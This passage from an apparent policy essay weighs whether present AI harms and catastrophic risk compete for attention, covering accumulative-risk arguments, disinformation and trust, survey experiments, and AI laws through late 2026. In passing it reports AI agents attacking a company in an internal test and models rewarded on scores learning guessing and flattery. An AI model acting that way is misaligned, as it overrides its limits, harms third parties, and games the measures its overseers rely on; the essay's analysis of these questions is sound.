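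The arms race has since become much more plausible, but it concerns frontier models, so it does little to show that a chatbot's bad advice contributes to catastrophe. Only the political route connects the two kinds of harm, and there is much less evidence for it.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present all this as a hypothesis and measure none of it. They compare the routes roughly by counting arrows, and find that rivalry between states affects five of the six dangers, but they warn that the count is speculative because an arrow doesn't show how strong an effect is. Their view that hacking matters for existential risk only through its effect on relations between countries now looks too narrow, because in July 2026 AI agents attacked a company with no government involved.

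A stronger claim is that small harms could add up to the catastrophe. Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, and most writing about extinction from AI has imagined one, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the *decisive* hypothesis and contrasts it with an *accumulative* one, in which many lesser disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

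Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. None of these problems would have ended civilisation on its own, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable markets crash. People riot, having long ago stopped believing official information, and governments are too busy at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

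One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity survived and recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. But the world also recovered from Covid, so the example supports the claim that trouble spreads, but not that it becomes permanent. The story also depends on a cyberattack that no unreliable chatbot could carry out, so it describes advanced AI harming a society that weaker AI has already damaged.

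Harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people repair them. Suppose AI does five points of damage a year on some scale of social health, and people repair a quarter of the accumulated damage each year. The damage then levels off at 20 points (5 ÷ 0.25). If they repair only a twentieth each year, it heads towards 100 and passes 50 in the fourteenth year. These numbers are invented, but they show that the hypothesis depends on repair being slow. It is much more plausible if AI damages the courts, newspapers and regulators that do the repairing, because each year's harm then makes the next year's harder to undo.

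Nobody has measured either rate or knows where the breaking point is. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still have to build and test models of these effects, and recommends two kinds of oversight in the meantime. Central bodies would control the most advanced AI, somewhat as treaties control nuclear weapons. Regulators in each sector would track smaller harms and share what they find, as financial regulators do with threats to the banking system. This second kind resembles the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, although their view of superintelligence is very different. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, money spent on combating fraud or deepfakes also provides some protection against catastrophe.

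### From false content to weaker control of AI

The political route can be checked one step at a time: AI makes false content that people believe, they lose trust in institutions, this makes governments less able to deal with serious dangers, and those governments then fail to control powerful AI.

**Belief.** People clearly believe some fakes, as the study of British fact checks found.

The few short experiments on whether AI fakes lower trust are inconclusive, and older research suggests that falsehoods don't lower trust in everything. Katherine Ognyanova and colleagues combined surveys of Americans with records of their web browsing around the 2018 midterm elections. People who had visited fake news sites came to trust the mainstream media less. Moderates and conservatives among them came to trust political institutions more, perhaps because Republicans were in power and the sites' content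 was favorable to them. False content can therefore increase support for a government, at least among people on its own side, though such support may not help it handle a crisis.

**Collective response.** The best evidence comes from the Covid pandemic. Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed people in Britain and the United States false claims about vaccines. In both countries, the share who said they would definitely get vaccinated fell by about six percentage points relative to people shown accurate information. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in government to Denmark's level everywhere would have prevented about 13% of infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%. Countries differ in many other ways, so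 these figures are rough.

**Control of powerful AI.** The comparison with Covid is weakest here, because vaccination needs the cooperation of millions of people, whereas a limit on frontier training needs that of a few companies and the officials who inspect them. Distrust could even help. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that people in low-trust countries want more regulation, even where they think the government is corrupt. Someone who trusts neither AI companies nor what they see online likewise has a reason to support strict rules. But public support for a law doesn't ensure that it is enforced well, and an international agreement would require governments to trust one another's inspections. It is therefore unclear whether a less trusting public would make powerful AI harder or easier to govern.

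A fake video could also do harm much more quickly, by deceiving one leader rather than slowly eroding public trust. The AI video of a coup in France fooled an African leader. A similar fake during a military crisis, when a president has minutes to decide, could do enormous damage even if everyone else saw through it. Nobody can say how likely that is.

Everyday and catastrophic failures may also have a common cause. People rewarded a measure of good behaviour, such as a test score or a user's approval, and got guessing, flattery and the Hugging Face attack instead. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that successes and failures with current AI could affect people's ability to control later systems. Researchers might therefore learn something about more dangerous agents from work on guessing and flattery, though a scoring rule that stops a chatbot from guessing won't stop an agent from attacking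 the scorer.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

The opposite worry was prominent in 2023, when Gebru and other critics of the pause letter wanted attention on harm already happening. That June, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes its conclusion: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

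The simplest version of the complaint is that individuals who read about extinction will care less about biased software or fake nudes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

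Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed their ratings.

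| What people rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested.*

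The fall of 0.42 is consistent with distraction and narrowly missed statistical significance, but the estimate in the larger third experiment was slightly positive. The other changes suggest, if anything, that reading about extinction makes people slightly more worried about everything AI might do. In all groups of the third experiment, people thought immediate harm was more likely than existential harm and rated the impact of the two about equally.

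These results are strong evidence against the simple version. They are weaker evidence about attention over months or years, because five headlines are unlikely to change anyone's priorities much. The ratings in the table also didn't require people to choose between the harms. Someone can give both nine out of ten, but a newspaper editor has to divide one front page between them and a regulator has to divide one budget. And the experiments took place two years before AI agents attacked real companies, so catastrophe may be a more compelling subject now.

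Experts don't divide neatly into two camps either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists each chose their three greatest concerns from 24 kinds of risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities tied at 21.6%. An even spread would have given each risk 12.5%, so the leading concern drew only about twice that. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the specialists' concerns but only 20th for severity. That may mean that people worry about familiar harms more than their size warrants, or that the severity scale missed something.

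### The argument about institutions

A better version of the complaint is about power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from real harm today.

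For each effect they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

- **Investment.** Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.
- **Executives.** They are prominent in policy debates, as rich companies' leaders are in most industries. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, so talking up a danger is an odd way to avoid regulation.
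- **Companies' framing.** The evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future was limited. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and Google took the feature offline.
- **Politicians.** In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

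They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. Removing bias from training data, for example, may seem urgent to someone worried about discrimination and useless to someone worried about losing control of AI. Most of their reasoning holds up, though there is reason to check it because one of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

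Two parts now look weaker. Amodei's September 2026 list of the risks of AI left out propaganda, and that omission is better evidence that the framing favors future risks than anything available in 2025. A federal judge blocked most of one of Newsom's deepfake laws within weeks, on free-speech grounds, so a governor signing a law shows that legislators paid attention to a harm, but not that anyone is safer.

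A larger difficulty is that attention to present harms can grow and still be less than it would have been without the competition. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) think the survey experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted, but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

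*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes how research on present harm could lose priority without anyone intending it. If "AI safety" comes to mean only preventing future catastrophe, that research ranks lower whatever its merits, unless someone can show that it also reduces catastrophic risk. Governments seeking advice on AI safety then don't invite experts on discrimination or fraud, and companies can talk about safety while resisting effective rules.

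In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But it also gave the institute a team to study criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child abuse. The change took some present harms off the agenda and added others, and the government's reason was national security more than fear of superintelligence.

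### What legislators have done

Laws are a better test of the institutional argument than opinions, because legislatures have limited time. If concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harm, governments should be passing laws on frontier models and neglecting the rest. The main measures look like this:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Restrains use? | Restrains capability? |
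|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Law since May 2025 | Yes: bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones | No |
| China's labelling rules | In force since September 2025 | Yes: visible labels and hidden marks on synthetic content | No |
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | In force since August 2026, with further duties from 2 December | Yes: disclosure, labels and marks | No |
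| EU AI Act, duties for the most powerful models | In force since August 2025 | Partly | Indirectly: developers must assess and reduce serious risks |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | Yes: notices to users and procedures for suicidal ones | No |
| California's frontier model law | In force since January 2026 | Partly | Indirectly: published safety plans and incident reports |
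| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposal in Congress | Yes: government could block dangerous models | Indirectly |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | Yes: approval before release | Indirectly |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Yes: testing and power to block release | Yes: government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of the laws in force limits how capable a model may be. The frontier laws mostly require developers to explain how they manage risk, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks. The strictest prohibitions in the table concern fake sexual images. If fear of catastrophe dominated legislatures, one would expect the strictest rules to apply to frontier models instead.

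The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person in it complains. It was the only bill listed under enacted legislation when the law firm Steptoe updated its *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* in December 2025.

Two reports give different start dates for the EU's duty to mark AI-generated content. Tridwip (2026), in *EU introduces world’s first AI law*, reports that since 2 August chatbots have had to identify themselves, generators have had to add machine-readable marks, and organisations have had to disclose deepfakes. AI-written text for the public also needs a label unless a person has reviewed it. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) dates the marking duty from 2 December, along with a new ban on intimate deepfakes. The later date for marking appears to apply to generators that were already on the market in August. China's rules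 go further on enforcement by requiring platforms to check uploads for hidden marks and label content that seems synthetic.

California is the clearest evidence against the idea that attention to one kind of risk displaces attention to the other. Governor Newsom signed the frontier model law on 29 September 2025 and the companion chatbot law two weeks later. The first requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Freire and colleagues describe the second as requiring companies to tell users that a companion chatbot isn't human if users could be misled, and to keep reminding minors. New York has also passed laws of both kinds, and the EU put both kinds of rules in one act.

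In Congress, the two kinds of bill have mostly stalled together. A House subcommittee approved more than a dozen bills on online harm to children, some of them about chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The broader ones ran into partisan disputes over enforcement and over whether federal law should override state law. Those disputes came seven months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the sudden interest in frontier models can't have caused them.

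The break-in changed what legislators proposed. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists several new bills on frontier security, including one that Senator Mark Warner introduced on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility. The original FRONTIER Act dates from the same week. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) shows that a bill against using AI to impersonate people for fraud had not moved past introduction. This could be an early sign of displacement, although frontier bills have not become law either. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

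Concern about present harms may also draw attention away from catastrophic risks. When Newsom vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill in 2024, one of his reasons was that its focus on the largest models overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. One veto does not show that present harms generally crowd out catastrophic risks, but the same caution applies to the usual complaint that catastrophic risks crowd out present harms.

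Counting laws can't show how many officials work on each problem, or what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Some present harms also get little legislation for other reasons. The US constitution protects much false speech, so a law against political misinformation is much harder to write than one against fake nudes. The record gives little support to the idea that one group has displaced the other, though it covers only a few months since frontier AI became urgent in Washington.

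### When both camps want the same rule

The two camps have sometimes won by working together. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their AI laws. The ban would have blocked state rules on frontier models and many on chatbots and deepfakes. Child-safety campaigners, musicians, state officials and people worried about superintelligence all opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The opponents all wanted states to be free to act, so they didn't have to agree about which AI risk was worse.

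The Great American AI Act, a newer proposal, tests that alliance. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, but it would also override some state laws for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the override mainly targets state laws about developing models. California's frontier law is therefore much more likely to be overridden than its chatbot law, and a group that cares only about children's safety might see little reason to object. According to ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the bill's attention to loss of control but opposed the override. Although he fears catastrophe, he defended state laws by citing the other camp's concerns, arguing that these laws already do far more for child safety and consumer protection than the bill would.

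Liability is another shared demand. A company that must pay for the damage its AI does has a reason to prevent both a chatbot's bad advice and an agent's cyberattack. The pause letter's signatories and its critics both wanted some form of this accountability. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That wording fits the Hugging Face case well. It may do less for a user harmed by a chatbot, who isn't obviously a third party. Liability also can't deter a company from causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

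Testing before release also appeals to both camps, but one wants to know whether a model can break into a power company, and the other wants to know how it answers a suicidal teenager. A regulator could test for both with the same access to the model, which would be cheaper than setting up two agencies. But the Great American AI Act's duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they would not cover a small company running a dangerous companion chatbot on an open-weight model.

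The three proposals in Congress differ most on what happens before release. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack because that came from an internal test. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use too. It would also let a centre in the Commerce Department limit capability growth or the resources used to build frontier models. Hashim and colleagues call the act the first bill to tackle pacing directly, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it has one Republican sponsor.

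Its supporters will probably need votes from people whose main concern is jobs, children or fraud. They may not care how fast a company trains its next model as long as the products on sale are safe. Many of the rules they want would not affect development. A company could label every synthetic image and remind every teenager that a chatbot isn't a person, and still build more capable models as fast as its chips allowed. If Congress passed only those rules, campaigners against superintelligence could find that their allies were satisfied.

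Restraining future AI could also leave the harms of current systems unaddressed. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Its single demand made it easier for people as far apart as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to sign. But such a ban would leave every existing voice cloner and fake-nude app in service, so a campaigner against deepfakes who had helped to win it would still need a separate law.
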